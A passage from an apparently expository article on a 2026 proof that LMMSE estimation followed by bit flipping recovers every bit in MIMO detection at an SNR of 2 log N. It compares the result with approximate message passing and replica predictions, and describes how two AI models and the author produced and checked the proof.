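The same bounds are useless for words with very few wrong bits. With k = 1 there are N error sets, and the probability bound for each is 2N^(−1/80), so their product is 2N^(79/80), which grows almost as fast as N.

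### The inner region and the constant 2

Close to the transmitted word, the proof has to use the exact size of the Gaussian tail. Suppose that ‖v‖² has its typical value, Nk. The penalty is then 4ρk, and the noise cancels it when w·v is at or below −√(ρN)·k. Since w·v has a standard deviation of √(Nk), this is a deviation of √(ρk) standard deviations. Its probability is Q(√(ρk)), and at ρ = 2 log N the approximation for the Gaussian tail gives

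Q(√(2k·log N)) ≈ N^(−k) / √(4πk·log N)

There are at most N^k/k! error sets of size k. Multiplying the two cancels the powers of N, and the expected number of words with k wrong bits that fit better than the transmitted one is at most about

1 / (k!·√(4πk·log N))

The factor k! makes these terms shrink rapidly as k increases. Their sum over all k is less than 1.72/√(4π·log N), which tends to zero as N grows. The one-bit calculation therefore extends to words with several wrong bits, which do not raise the threshold.

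At a general SNR of c·log N, the same product is

N^(k(1 − c/2)) / (k!·√(2πck·log N))

If the constant c is above 2, a negative power of N makes every term shrink quickly. If c is below 2, the power is positive, and even the term for one wrong bit grows without limit. This growth shows only that the union bound fails, but the converse proof shows separately that ML detection also fails at these SNRs.

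For 1,000 bits, the expected numbers of better-fitting words are roughly as follows:

| Wrong bits, k | Error sets of this size | SNR of log N | SNR of 2 log N | SNR of 3 log N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.0027 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 50 | 0.037 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 440 | 0.010 | 0.0000003 |

At half the threshold, larger error sets make matters worse. At the threshold and above, they matter less and less. (These figures assume that every v has its typical length. Variation in the lengths raises the entry for three wrong bits at 2 log N by about half, for example, but the pattern stays the same.)

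### Making the calculation exact

A rigorous version has to allow for columns whose sum is shorter or longer than usual. If the proof allowed an error of 25%, as in the outer region, the exponent of N would change by a fixed factor. The powers of N would no longer cancel at 2 log N, and the proof would work only for a larger constant. The allowed error therefore has to shrink as N grows. Papailiopoulos uses

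ε = 1/(log N)^(5/4)

and requires ‖v‖² to lie within a factor of 1 ± ε of Nk for every error set in the inner region.

A single error set violates this stricter condition with probability at most 2e^(−N/(8(log N)^(5/2))). This is much larger than e^(−N/128) for large N, so the union bound can cover fewer sets. The inner region is small enough because the logarithm of its number of words is of order N·log log N/(log N)³. The whole ball would be too large, so the proof needs two regions.

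The exact exponents have no special significance. With the boundary between the regions at N/(log N)³, the exponent in ε could be any number that is at least 1 and less than 3/2, and Papailiopoulos chose the midpoint, 5/4.

The noise bound also leaves a little room below complete cancellation. It requires the magnitude of w·v to be at most (1 − 4ε)·√(ρN)·k. Together with the allowed error in ‖v‖², this raises the bound on the failure probability for one error set by a factor of at most

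N^(9εk) = e^(9k/(log N)^(1/4))

which is at most 2^k once N is large enough. The factorial k! grows faster than 2^k, so the sum over all k stays bounded. Once the lengths are under control, the probability that the noise bound fails for any error set in the inner region is at most about 12.8/√(log N). This tends to zero, though slowly.

With the least favourable values, the two identities now give:

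- The excess cost is at least 4·[(1 − ε) − (1 − 4ε)]·ρk = 12ερk.
- The excess cost is at most 8ρk.
- The summed gain is at least 4·[2(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) − (1 − 4ε)]·ρk = 4ερk.

Correcting some wrong bit therefore lowers the cost by at least 4ερ, or 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4). Every wrong word in the ball has a higher cost than the transmitted word, and none is a local minimum. There may be many local minima outside the ball, but the proof does not cover words there.

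If both noise bounds hold at an SNR of 2 log N, they also hold at every higher SNR. Raising ρ increases the amount of noise the proof allows in w·v, but doesn't change w·v for a given channel, noise and error set.

### The guaranteed gain shrinks

量子位 reports that the guaranteed decrease per flip has a lower limit that does not tend to zero as N grows. This is true in the outer region, where the guarantee is ρ/2, but not in the inner region. At an SNR of 2 log N, the guarantee there is

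4ρ/(log N)^(5/4) = 8/(log N)^(1/4)

which does tend to zero. The formula gives 4.9 for a thousand bits, 4.1 for a million and 2.1 for N = 10^100.

The argument works even if the lower limit on the gain shrinks as N grows, because the search accepts any flip that gains at least 1/N, and 1/N shrinks far faster than 8/(log N)^(1/4). Actual gains can be much larger and need not shrink at all, since the formula is a lower bound that allows for the noise cancelling nearly the whole penalty.

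### A flip can spoil a correct bit

Even when a good correction exists, the search may not make it. The search flips the bit that lowers the objective function most, and that bit may already be correct.

A noiseless link with three antennas at each end can show this. Let ρ = 3, so that √(ρ/N) = 1, and let the channel matrix have the rows (5, −2, −2), (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The transmitter sends (+1, +1, +1), and the search is currently at (−1, −1, +1), where the first two bits are wrong. Correcting the first bit would lower the cost by 20, and correcting the second would not change it. Spoiling the third bit lowers it by 28, because the third column partly cancels the error from the first. The search then proceeds as follows:

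| Current word | Wrong bits | Cost | Best flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1) | 2 | 100 | bit 3, gain 28 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 3 | 72 | bit 2, gain 32 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | 2 | 40 | bit 1, gain 20 |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 1 | 20 | bit 3, gain 20 |
| (+1, +1, +1), the word sent | 0 | 0 | none |

The search flips the third bit twice and needs four flips to correct two errors. The number of wrong bits rises before it falls, while the cost falls at every step. A proof that measured progress by the number of wrong bits would fail at the first flip, so Papailiopoulos tracks the cost instead.

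If the bounds hold and only one bit is wrong, the search always corrects it. Flipping that bit gives the transmitted word, which has the lowest cost in the ball, so no other flip can lower the cost more.

### The cost barrier

The number of wrong bits can rise, so the proof must show that the search never leaves the ball, because the bounds don't apply outside it. The rest of the argument involves no probability. It assumes a channel and noise for which the first guess is close enough and all the bounds hold, and shows that the search must then succeed.

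The level of a guess is its excess cost divided by ρN/(log N)^(1/4). The first guess has at most N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits, and each adds at most 8ρ to the bound on the excess cost, so the search starts at level 8 or lower.

The words at the edge of the ball have 4N/(log N)^(1/4) wrong bits. They belong to the outer region, where the excess cost is at least 2.5ρ per wrong bit. Their level is therefore at least 2.5 × 4 = 10. (Rounding the numbers of wrong bits up to whole numbers changes these levels slightly, but for large N the gap between 8 and 10 easily covers the difference.)

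Each flip changes the number of wrong bits by exactly one, so the search cannot leave the ball without first visiting a word on its edge, at level 10 or higher. The search starts at level 8 or lower and every flip lowers the cost, so it can never reach the edge.

This also explains the factor of four in the size of the ball. The argument works for any factor above 3.2, but a factor of three would guarantee only that the edge lies above level 7.5, which is too low.

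量子位 calls this barrier a guardrail and correctly notes that the number of wrong bits may rise for a while. It also writes that the cost rises with the number of wrong bits, but this is not always true. In the three-antenna example, the cost fell from 100 to 72 as the number of wrong bits rose from two to three. The proof requires only that every word at the edge has a higher cost than the first guess.

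### Reaching the transmitted word

Inside the ball, the search cannot stop at a wrong word, because some flip always lowers the cost by at least 4ρ/(log N)^(5/4), which for large N is well above the required minimum of 1/N. At the transmitted word, every flip would raise the cost, so the search stops. The only remaining way to fail is to reach the flip limit before the transmitted word.

The excess cost at the start limits the number of flips. As long as the search is at a wrong word in the ball, its excess cost is positive, so the flips so far cannot have lowered the cost by more than the starting amount. Dividing this amount by the smallest guaranteed gain gives

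(8ρN/(log N)^(1/4)) / (4ρ/(log N)^(5/4)) = 2N·log N

The SNR cancels, so the same count applies at every SNR of 2 log N or higher. After allowing for rounding, Papailiopoulos proves that the search reaches the transmitted word in fewer than 4N·log N flips. The detector's limit of 4N⌈log₂N⌉ flips is larger because a base-2 logarithm is about 1.44 times the natural logarithm. For N = 1,000, 4N·log N is about 27,600 and the limit is 40,000.

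This count is very pessimistic because it combines the highest possible starting cost with the smallest gain the proof guarantees anywhere in the ball. Treating the regions separately gives a much lower number from the same bounds. Each flip from a word in the outer region gains at least ρ/2, so there can be at most about 16N/(log N)^(1/4) of these. When the search first enters the inner region, its excess cost is at most about 8ρN/(log N)³, so there can be at most about 2N/(log N)^(7/4) flips from words in that region.

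The total is therefore at most a constant times N/(log N)^(1/4), so the number of flips per bit tends to zero as N grows. This fits Sun's simulations, in which the average was always below one flip per bit. Papailiopoulos does not make this refinement. It would not improve the detector's overall running time of order N³, because the LMMSE step takes most of that time.

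## What statistical physics had already predicted

The value 2 log N also follows from a theory that physicists and information theorists had been developing for the same random model since 2002. The theory includes a fast algorithm, approximate message passing (AMP), whose average error can be calculated exactly in the limit of large systems. Florent Krzakala, Andrea Montanari and Lenka Zdeborová, who had helped build the theory, commented on the 2026 result after it became public. The main dispute over the new theorem's novelty is how much of it the older theory already contained.

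### The same model under another name

Dividing the received signal by √ρ gives

ỹ = Ax* + w̃

Here A = H/√N is the channel matrix, scaled so that each column has length close to 1, and the entries of the noise w̃ have variance 1/ρ. Random linear estimation means recovering a list of numbers from noisy, randomly weighted sums of them. Barbier, Macris, Krzakala and a colleague studied this task in *Mutual Information and Optimality of Approximate Message-Passing in Random Linear Estimation* (2017), for many kinds of unknowns and any fixed ratio of observations to unknowns. MIMO detection is the case with one observation per unknown and unknowns of +1 or −1.

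In the physics literature, the signs are random and equally likely, while Papailiopoulos proves a bound for every fixed word. This difference doesn't matter, because the Gaussian channel's symmetry makes all words equally hard to recover.

### One round of AMP

AMP keeps an estimate m of the transmitted word. The entries of m lie between −1 and +1, and all of them start at zero. Each round has three steps:

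1. Compute the corrected residual z = ỹ − Am + κ·z_old, where z_old is the residual from the previous round (zero at the start) and κ is a number explained below.
2. Compute c = m + Aᵀz. Each entry of c behaves like the true sign plus Gaussian noise of some variance τ².
3. Replace each entry of m with tanh(c_i/τ²).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1. If c_i is a random sign plus Gaussian noise of variance τ², then tanh(c_i/τ²) is the average value of the sign given c_i, which is the estimate with the lowest mean squared error. An entry of 0.5 becomes 0.46 when τ² is 1, because the noise could easily have produced it from either sign. When τ² is 0.1, the same entry becomes 0.9999. The detector takes the signs of c as its final decision.

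Every round uses the same matrix A, so m depends on A after the first round. The correction κ·z_old keeps the errors in c looking like fresh Gaussian noise despite this dependence. For signs, κ is the average of 1 − m_i², divided by the previous round's τ².

AMP is closely related to equations that David Thouless, Philip Anderson and Richard Palmer wrote in the 1970s for spin glasses, magnetic materials with random interactions. According to slides Zdeborová presented in 2018 at the KITP, a physics institute in Santa Barbara, researchers who ran these equations as an algorithm used quantities from the wrong rounds, so the calculation did not converge. The mathematician Erwin Bolthausen corrected this in about 2008. For linear estimation, Barbier and colleagues trace the algorithm to work on CDMA. It became popular after 2009, when David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Montanari applied it to compressed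 sensing, which recovers a list of mostly zeros from few measurements.

### State evolution

The variance τ² can be predicted without running the algorithm. Ignoring the correction term, the second step gives

c = x* + (AᵀA − I)(x* − m) + Aᵀw̃

The last term is the receiver noise, with variance close to 1/ρ. The middle term is interference from bits that m has not yet settled. Each off-diagonal entry of AᵀA has variance 1/N, so if m did not depend on A, the interference would have a variance equal to the mean squared error of m. The correction makes the same formula valid in later rounds. Writing mmse(γ) for the lowest possible mean squared error when estimating one random sign at SNR γ, the variance in the next round is

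new τ² = 1/ρ + mmse(1/τ²)

This recursion is called state evolution. It starts from τ² = 1/ρ + 1, because an estimate of all zeros has a mean squared error of 1. Iterating it numerically at ρ = 13.8, the threshold value for 1,000 bits, gives:

| Round | Mean squared error of m at the start | SNR of each entry of c, 1/τ² | Predicted wrong bits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 167 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.84 | 88 |
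| 3 | 0.26 | 3.04 | 41 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 5.17 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 9.32 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.0035 | 13.2 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.0004 | 13.7 | 0.11 |

Strictly, these predictions hold for very large systems at a fixed SNR of 13.8, so for a real 1,000-bit word they are only estimates.

AMP's first round is the matched filter, which gets about one bit in six wrong. By the fourth round, AMP has overtaken LMMSE, whose SNR after detection is 3.25 at this point. LMMSE treats each unknown as an arbitrary number, which leaves much of the interference in its estimates. AMP uses the fact that each unknown is either +1 or −1. Once most bits are fairly certain, AMP can subtract their contributions almost completely, which makes the remaining bits clearer in the next round.

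At the end, the interference is negligible next to the noise. The mean squared error is about 0.0003, while 1/ρ is 0.072. Each entry of c then has an SNR very close to ρ, and its sign is wrong with probability about Q(√ρ), the error rate of a receiver that already knows the other N − 1 bits. The expected number of wrong bits is N·Q(√ρ), the same as the expected number of better one-bit neighbours, so the theory predicts the same threshold, including the smaller log log N term.

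### The replica method

State evolution describes one algorithm. The replica method predicts the lowest error that any algorithm can achieve, however slow. It starts from the sum

Z = Σ e^(−f(x)/2), taken over all 2^N words x

Physicists call Z the partition function. Each term of Z is proportional to the probability of one word given the received signal, and the average of log Z determines how much information the signal carries about the word.

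Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, so the method uses the fact that (Zⁿ − 1)/n tends to log Z as n tends to zero. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is a sum over n copies of the word, called replicas, which share the same channel and noise, and its average is easier to calculate. The physicist then treats the formula as valid for every positive n and lets n shrink to zero. This step has no general justification. The calculation also assumes replica symmetry, which means that every pair of replicas is related in the same way.

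For signs on a square channel, the result is a function of one number E, a candidate for the mean squared error:

F(E) = ½·[log(1 + ρE) − ρE/(1 + ρE)] + I(1/(1/ρ + E))

I(γ) is the information, in natural-logarithm units, that one observation at SNR γ gives about a random sign. The replica method predicts that the lowest achievable mean squared error is the value of E that minimises F. Differentiating gives

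F′(E) = (E − mmse(1/(1/ρ + E))) / (2(1/ρ + E)²)

The derivative is zero exactly when E equals mmse(1/(1/ρ + E)), which is also the condition for state evolution to stop changing. The calculations for the best possible detector and for a fast algorithm therefore lead to the same equation.

State evolution and the minimum of F can still give different answers if the equation has several solutions. State evolution starts at a high error and stops at the first solution it reaches, but F may be lowest at a smaller error. The range of noise levels where this happens is called the hard phase, and Barbier and colleagues write that researchers believe no fast algorithm reaches the lowest error there.

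Toshiyuki Tanaka derived the replica formula for binary CDMA in 2002, and Dongning Guo and Verdú extended it to other signals in 2005. Barbier and colleagues then proved it for signals that take finitely many values, provided F has at most three stationary points. They also proved that outside the hard phase, AMP reaches the lowest mean squared error any method can achieve.

### The critics' case

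Krzakala's reply, posted on X on 9 August 2026, is titled "MIMO, AMP, replicas, and what AI may really have changed". Papailiopoulos cites it as a discussion of the AMP prediction and its relation to recovering every bit. In the acknowledgments, Papailiopoulos also thanks Krzakala, Montanari and Zdeborová for public comments that "sharpened the comparison" with AMP, rigorous replica formulas and a related problem called Z₂ synchronization.

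Published work gave strong reasons to expect the 2026 theorem. The model was familiar, the threshold followed from a short calculation, and a fast algorithm with a proven average error was available. Liu, Hsieh and Venkataramanan (2024), in *Coded Many-User Multiple Access via Approximate Message Passing*, call AMP the best known technique for efficiently decoding binary CDMA with random signature sequences. Binary CDMA is the same model as square MIMO detection when the sequences are Gaussian and there are as many users as observations.

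*Optimal Data Detection in Large MIMO* (Jeon, Ghods and colleagues, 2018) had also adapted AMP to MIMO with complex-valued signals and compared it with the detector that minimises each symbol's error probability. For a square Gaussian channel where each antenna sends two bits, the two have the same error rate in the large-system limit. In simulations with 128 antennas at each end, AMP came close to that limit after a few rounds. This is also evidence that the square binary model has no hard phase, so a specialist would have had good reason to expect fast detection to match exhaustive search.

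AMP may also be faster than the detector in the new theorem. Each round of AMP needs only two multiplications by an N×N matrix, which take order N² operations, while LMMSE takes order N³.

Papailiopoulos accepts much of this and calls the AMP picture "genuine prior understanding, not merely a formal analogy". The paper differs from the critics' position, as far as the published theorems can represent that position, on whether the prediction had already been proved.

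### Why the prediction was not a theorem

The AMP theorems apply as N grows with the SNR and the number of rounds held fixed. The question about exact recovery requires the SNR to grow with N, and a result proved for every fixed SNR may fail in that case.

Suppose a detector got a fraction e^ρ/N² of its bits wrong. At any fixed ρ this fraction tends to zero as N grows, so the detector would count as perfect in the limit under a theorem about fixed SNRs. But at ρ = 2 log N the fraction equals 1 for every N. Nobody expects AMP to behave like this, but the fixed-SNR theorems alone do not exclude it.

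The theorem has no fixed-SNR version from which the growing-SNR version could follow, because exact recovery without a code requires an SNR that rises with N.

The other difficulty is that the theorems describe averages over bits. The average error rate can tend to zero while the number of wrong bits grows, so it does not establish whether all the bits are right. An average is a sensible measure in the setting of Liu and colleagues, where the bits belong to different users and one user's error need not harm another.

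Box relaxation is a precedent for this kind of prediction. In 2018 Thrampoulidis and colleagues calculated its error rate at fixed SNR, and at high SNR their formula is close to Q(√(ρ/2)). Setting N·Q(√(ρ/2)) equal to 1 gives a threshold of about 4 log N for recovering every bit. In 2020 Hu and Lu extended the analysis to growing SNR and proved that this prediction is correct, including its log log N correction. The precedent makes the AMP prediction more credible. Because the proof for box relaxation took a separate paper, it also shows why researchers would count a proof of the AMP prediction as a new result.

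### What an AMP proof would need

Papailiopoulos lists several requirements for turning the prediction into a proof about every bit:

- Error bounds for finite N that remain valid while the SNR grows like log N.
- A failure probability for each bit that is much smaller than 1/N, so that a union bound over all N bits still tends to zero.
- Control over all the rounds, whose number might have to grow with N.
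- A sufficiently accurate value for the noise variance affecting each bit.

The last requirement is strict because the tail of a Gaussian distribution is very sensitive to the variance. If the variance τ² exceeds its predicted value by a small fraction δ, the error rate rises by a factor of about e^(ρδ/2), or N^δ at the threshold. A 10% error in the variance roughly doubles the number of wrong bits at N = 1,000 and nearly quadruples it at N = 1,000,000. Any fixed percentage error in the variance eventually produces many wrong bits, so the permitted error must shrink as N grows.

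The number of rounds looks like less of a problem. At ρ = 27.6, the threshold for a million bits, state evolution comes very close to its final value after five updates. Each round's interference shrinks roughly exponentially in the SNR reached in the previous round, so a much larger system should need only a few more rounds. A proof would still have to bound the difference between the real algorithm and state evolution in each round.

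Zhigang Bao, Qiyang Han and Xiaocong Xu supplied a possible starting point in *A leave-one-out approach to approximate message passing* (2025). Their argument is of the same kind as the one that bounds the trace for LMMSE by removing one row at a time. Their results describe individual entries of AMP's estimates at finite N, whereas state evolution describes averages in the limit. This is the type of information a union bound over bits requires, and Papailiopoulos says that it makes an AMP proof plausible. The paper reports no published work that carries out the remaining steps at ρ = 2 log N. (GPT-5.6 also wrote an AMP proof, which the next section covers.)

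The 2026 proof avoids these requirements. Its first stage can leave many bits wrong, so the proof does not depend on the error probability of an individual bit.

### What the paper claims as new

An appendix lists what Papailiopoulos does not claim to have discovered, including the random model, its other interpretations in coding, CDMA and regression, the AMP and replica predictions of the threshold, the two-stage design, and local search.

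The remaining claim is narrow. To Papailiopoulos's knowledge, no earlier published theorem gives a polynomial-time detector whose probability of any wrong bit tends to zero on this channel, for every transmitted word and every SNR of at least 2 log N. The AMP results described above don't contradict that claim, but they weaken any suggestion that the threshold's location was unknown until 2026, or that the existence of a fast detector there should have surprised specialists.

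Some of the other interpretations come with recovery theorems of their own, and Papailiopoulos checks whether any of them already covers MIMO detection. One interpretation replaces each sign with a 0 or a 1. Let b* = (x* + 1)/2, where adding 1 means adding it to every entry. Because the receiver knows H, it can add √(ρ/N) times the sum of H's columns to the received signal, which gives

2√(ρ/N)·Hb* + w

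The task is now to find which entries of b* are nonzero. For a word with equally many signs of each kind, half of them are. Several methods solve versions of this problem, but their conditions exclude the case needed here:

- Gao and Zhang (2022) require the share of nonzero entries to stay below one half, and also to shrink as the list grows if there is only one observation per unknown.
- The polynomial-time method of Mazumdar and Sangwan (2025) needs on the order of N log N observations in this case, while a square channel provides N.
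- Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021) recover lists with many nonzero entries exactly, but with N observations their proof tolerates only exponentially small noise.

In another reformulation, the receiver removes from each column of H the part that points along the received signal. In suitable coordinates, the rows of the resulting matrix are independent random vectors that vary less in the direction of x* than in other directions. At ρ = 13.8, their variance along x* is about 7% of their variance in other directions. Zadik and colleagues (2022) gave an algorithm that finds a hidden word like x* when this variance is exactly zero. The algorithm relies on exact algebraic relations that no longer hold when there is any noise, so it does not solve the MIMO problem either.

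### Synchronization and hidden communities

The comparison with Z₂ synchronization is closer. In that problem, there are again N unknown signs, but the data consist of a noisy measurement of the product x_i·x_j for every pair. In a standard scaling, the measurement is

M_ij = (λ/N)·x_i·x_j + W_ij

where λ sets the signal strength and the noise W_ij has variance 1/N for each pair. Reversing all the signs leaves the products unchanged, so the best possible result is the correct word up to a single overall reversal.

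The same kind of counting gives the threshold. If someone knew every sign except x_i, they could multiply each M_ij by x_j and sum over j. For large N, the sum is close to λx_i plus a standard Gaussian variable, so the sum has the wrong sign with probability Q(λ). The expected number of such errors, N·Q(λ), falls to about 1 when λ² is near 2 log N.

Researchers already knew that polynomial-time algorithms can recover every sign at the sharp threshold in this problem. Papailiopoulos cites Fei and Chen (2020) on semidefinite relaxation, which does this without a separate cleanup stage. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2016) proved a corresponding result for community recovery, which means dividing the members of a network into hidden groups using only the links between them. Abbe, Bandeira and Hall (2016) studied exact community recovery with a design closer to the MIMO detector, first finding the groups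 approximately and then correcting individual members.

These results made it reasonable to hope that MIMO detection would also have no gap, and that rough recovery followed by cleanup could prove it. They do not transfer directly because the noise has a different structure. Every pair in synchronization has its own independent noise, while in MIMO detection the same matrix H determines both the interference between bits and the noise in the matched filter output. The resulting errors are correlated, so a proof has to control them together. The same type of algorithm can also perform differently on similar problems. Semidefinite relaxation reaches the sharp threshold in synchronization but has no exact-recovery theorem at logarithmic SNR for the square MIMO channel.

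### Later work

*Approximate Message Passing with Random Initialization for Phase Retrieval*, from August 2026, after the announcement, analyzes how AMP recovers a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases. It proves that AMP, starting from a random guess, finds an estimate with a definite correlation to the signal within order log n rounds, where n measures the problem's size. The proof splits each estimate into a signal part, a Gaussian part and a residual, and shows that the residual stays small over a number of rounds that grows with n. An AMP proof for MIMO might need similar control of the residual over a growing number of rounds, but it would also need the much stronger bounds for individual bits.

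*Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (November 2026) compares AMP with every estimator that is a polynomial in the data, for the family of models that includes Z₂ synchronization. Polynomials of degree about log n can match AMP's accuracy, and under a stability condition, no polynomial whose degree grows more slowly than n can do better. Since researchers often use polynomials of degree about log n as a stand-in for fast algorithms, the result supports the view that AMP is the best fast method for these models. The paper measures accuracy by mean squared error, so the theorem does not determine when every sign is correct.

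As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to complete the AMP route for MIMO detection, narrow the band below 2 log N, or extend Papailiopoulos's theorem to other channels.

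## How the models and the author produced and checked the proof

The proof took seven days, according to a 量子位 article of 9 August 2026 that paraphrases Papailiopoulos's own account and is the source for most of the detail about that week. The article dates the result to the previous week, so the work probably took place in late July and early August. The paper describes the process in a single footnote, and neither of its two appendices contains prompts or transcripts, so outsiders can check the proof but cannot verify how it was produced.

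### The week of work

Papailiopoulos gave both models the problem he had first tried to solve in 2009, as a first-year doctoral student. Each soon produced what looked like a complete proof that a fast detector recovers every bit at an SNR of 2 log N. GPT-5.6 built its proof on approximate message passing (AMP). Claude Fable 5 built its proof on the rounded LMMSE estimate followed by bit flipping, a method engineers already used but nobody had proved to work at this SNR.

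Papailiopoulos chose Fable 5's proof. According to 量子位, he had never fully mastered the analysis of AMP, which probably explains the choice. His choice also determined which detector the theorem covers. AMP may need less computation than LMMSE, so a proof for AMP might have given the same guarantee for a faster detector. The September paper does not include GPT-5.6's proof, which, if correct, would also have turned the physicists' prediction into a theorem.

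Papailiopoulos then had GPT-5.6 check Fable 5's proof and repair the gaps in it. 量子位 does not describe these gaps, but they are a reason for caution about both original proofs, because both had looked complete. 量子位 reports no similar check of the AMP proof.

量子位 calls the repaired version a "wall of symbols". Its variables referred to chains of other variables, and the argument used tools from matrix analysis that Papailiopoulos did not understand. The proof may already have been correct, but he could not vouch for it.

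For the next few days, he had the two models repeatedly simplify each other's arguments. They had to keep the threshold at 2 log N but could change anything else, as long as he could follow the result. By the end of the week he had a proof he could check by hand, and he says he verified it from beginning to end.

The condition ruled out simplifying the proof by using only rough bounds. The proof uses rough bounds for words with many wrong bits and much finer ones for words with few, and it would be several pages shorter without the finer ones. But for a single wrong bit, the rough limit on the noise can fail with probability up to 2e^(−ρ/160), and any of the N bits could be the wrong one, so the union bound tends to zero only if ρ is above 160 log N. (This figure follows from the paper's bounds but does not appear there, and better-chosen constants would lower it.) The resulting theorem would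 have been true and easier to read, but much weaker than the one Hu and Lu proved for box relaxation in 2020, which needs an SNR of only 4 log N.

Other parts of the proof needed less precision. For example, its upper bound on the average squared error of the LMMSE estimate is almost three times the value that random-matrix theory predicts.

The paper's layout also helps readers check it. The main argument takes about 30 pages, and Papailiopoulos introduces each lemma with the question it answers, such as whether some wrong bit offers progress. The last part of the recovery proof is a deterministic argument about costs and flips, which readers can check without knowing probability theory.

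### Who contributed what

The footnote credits GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 with proving the results and drafting the first manuscript. Papailiopoulos posed the problem, directed several rounds of simplification, verified all the mathematical arguments and edited the manuscript, and he "takes full responsibility for its content". Together with 量子位's account, this gives the following division:

| Part of the work | Papailiopoulos | GPT-5.6 | Claude Fable 5 |
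|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Posed it | – | – |
| Approach | Chose between the two | AMP | LMMSE and bit flipping |
| First proof | – | An AMP proof, which the paper does not use | The proof that the paper grew out of |
| Repair | Asked for it | Filled the gaps in Fable 5's proof | – |
| Simplification | Set the condition and decided what was clear enough | Rewrote Fable 5's arguments | Rewrote GPT-5.6's arguments |
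| Checking | Verified the final proof | Checked Fable 5's first proof | – |
| Writing | Edited the manuscript | Shared the first draft | Shared the first draft |

The footnote credits the two models jointly, and 量子位 distinguishes their work only on the original proofs and the repair. Neither account credits a specific model with the ball of nearby words, the cost barrier or the proof that ML detection fails below the threshold.

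Fable 5 contributed an argument that an old detector works, and not the detector itself.

Credit for the simplification is hard to divide. The models did the rewriting, but any passage that Papailiopoulos could not understand needed more work. A specialist in random matrices might have accepted the repaired proof without simplifying it and published a correct paper that few radio engineers could read.

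Papailiopoulos also chose to return to the question. *US Professor Uses AI to Solve 25-Year-Old Wireless Problem* (Sakthivel, 2026) paraphrases a post on X in which he attributed the breakthrough to asking a question that few researchers still pursued and recognising that AI could help. The proof's tools are decades old, which supports the idea that neglect helped to keep the problem open. Robert Gordon published bounds on the Gaussian tail in 1941, Sherman and Morrison published their matrix formula in 1950, and McDiarmid's inequality dates from 1989. In principle, someone could have assembled the proof as soon as Hansen and colleagues identified the threshold in 2009. But several capable researchers, including Papailiopoulos, worked on the problem after that without finding the proof.

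### One author

Papailiopoulos is the paper's only author. The abstract opens with the customary "We prove", so a reader who skips the footnote would not learn that the models found the proof.

News reports divided the credit differently. The University of Wisconsin-Madison press summary attributes the announcement to its "researchers" and says Papailiopoulos led the work, which suggests a team. 量子位 credits the two models in a heading, but its closing line says Papailiopoulos finally solved the problem himself. Sakthivel says the models searched the more likely signal combinations so that nobody had to test every one, which confuses the models with the detector. The models wrote a proof about a short classical algorithm, which a receiver can run without a language model.

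Papailiopoulos had help from colleagues, whom he thanks in the acknowledgments. Kangwook Lee, Jason D. Lee and Samet Oymak talked with him early on and encouraged him, and Jy-yong Sohn read an early draft. Mahdi Soltanolkotabi discussed AMP and the difference between a guarantee for one fixed signal and one for all signals at once. Christos Thrampoulidis, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis of box relaxation's error rate, discussed that method and its literature.

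David Tse, a co-author of the 2000 paper on multiuser detection at high SNR, gave historical perspective and stressed that the result concerns uncoded transmission. Babak Hassibi, whose 2001 paper with Vikalo is the start of the "25-year" count, asked about extensions and the random-walk approach. Alexandros Dimakis had discussed the problem with Papailiopoulos during the PhD. The acknowledgments do not credit any of these people with a step of the proof.

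### What line-by-line checking can establish

Many numbers in this proof matter, and a reader can catch a wrong one by redoing the arithmetic. For example, the proof limits the noise term to ρk/8 for a word with k wrong bits in the outer part of the ball. If a draft had used ρk/4 instead, the guaranteed excess cost at the edge of the ball would fall from 2.5ρ to 2ρ per wrong bit. That is no higher than the proof's limit on the starting cost, so the search might be able to leave the ball. The guaranteed gain from correcting a wrong bit would also fall from ρ/2 to zero, so the search might get stuck.

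Mistakes of this kind are often easy to fix. The proof allows the squared lengths in this region to vary by 25%, but it would also hold with 10% for large enough N.

It is harder to notice when a step uses a true theorem where its conditions do not hold. The 2008 argument of Mohammed and colleagues has this flaw because it applies a statement about a fixed word to the word the search returned. Redoing the algebra would not expose the error. The reader has to check, at each step, which quantities a bound treats as fixed. The 2026 paper discusses this gap, so Papailiopoulos knew what kind of mistake to look for.

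A computer can test some of the formulas without a formal proof. The identities for the excess cost and the summed gain hold for every channel, noise vector and word, so a short program can substitute random numbers and compare the two sides. A wrong sign or a missing factor of 2 would show up at once. The probability bounds are much harder to test this way because they concern arbitrarily large N. A simulation of a thousand bits could show the detector working well even if the proof contained an error.

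The check's main weakness is that it depended largely on one person. Papailiopoulos had been interested in this result since 2009 and had spent days revising the text until it made sense to him. A reader in that position can easily accept a familiar-looking step without checking whether it holds.

The models' checks do not fully make up for this. GPT-5.6 examined an early version, and any later rewrite could have introduced a new gap, so only a check of the final text applies to the published proof. The two models may also miss the same errors, since they were probably trained on much of the same literature.

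Others could check the argument once it was public. Krzakala, Montanari and Zdeborová, who are experts on the random model, commented on the result, but the acknowledgments mention no corrections from them to the proof. This is mild evidence that the proof is sound, because specialists who doubted the result's novelty would have had good reason to point out an error.

Checking every line of a proof also doesn't show whether a theorem is new, because that depends on the literature. Here, comments from colleagues and critics were more useful than another reading of the proof would have been.

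### The choice against Lean

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean, and a program tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. The user can mark a missing step with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean flags. If the proof compiles without errors or placeholders and adds no axioms, the theorem is proved as written.

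On a Lean community forum, West (2025) described how GPT-5 completed a proof by making small changes until Lean reported no errors. West asked whether it matters how a proof came about, as long as the user understands the final theorem. Another user, Ruben Van de Velde, replied that this works for getting Lean to accept a proof, but maybe not for learning what you are doing.

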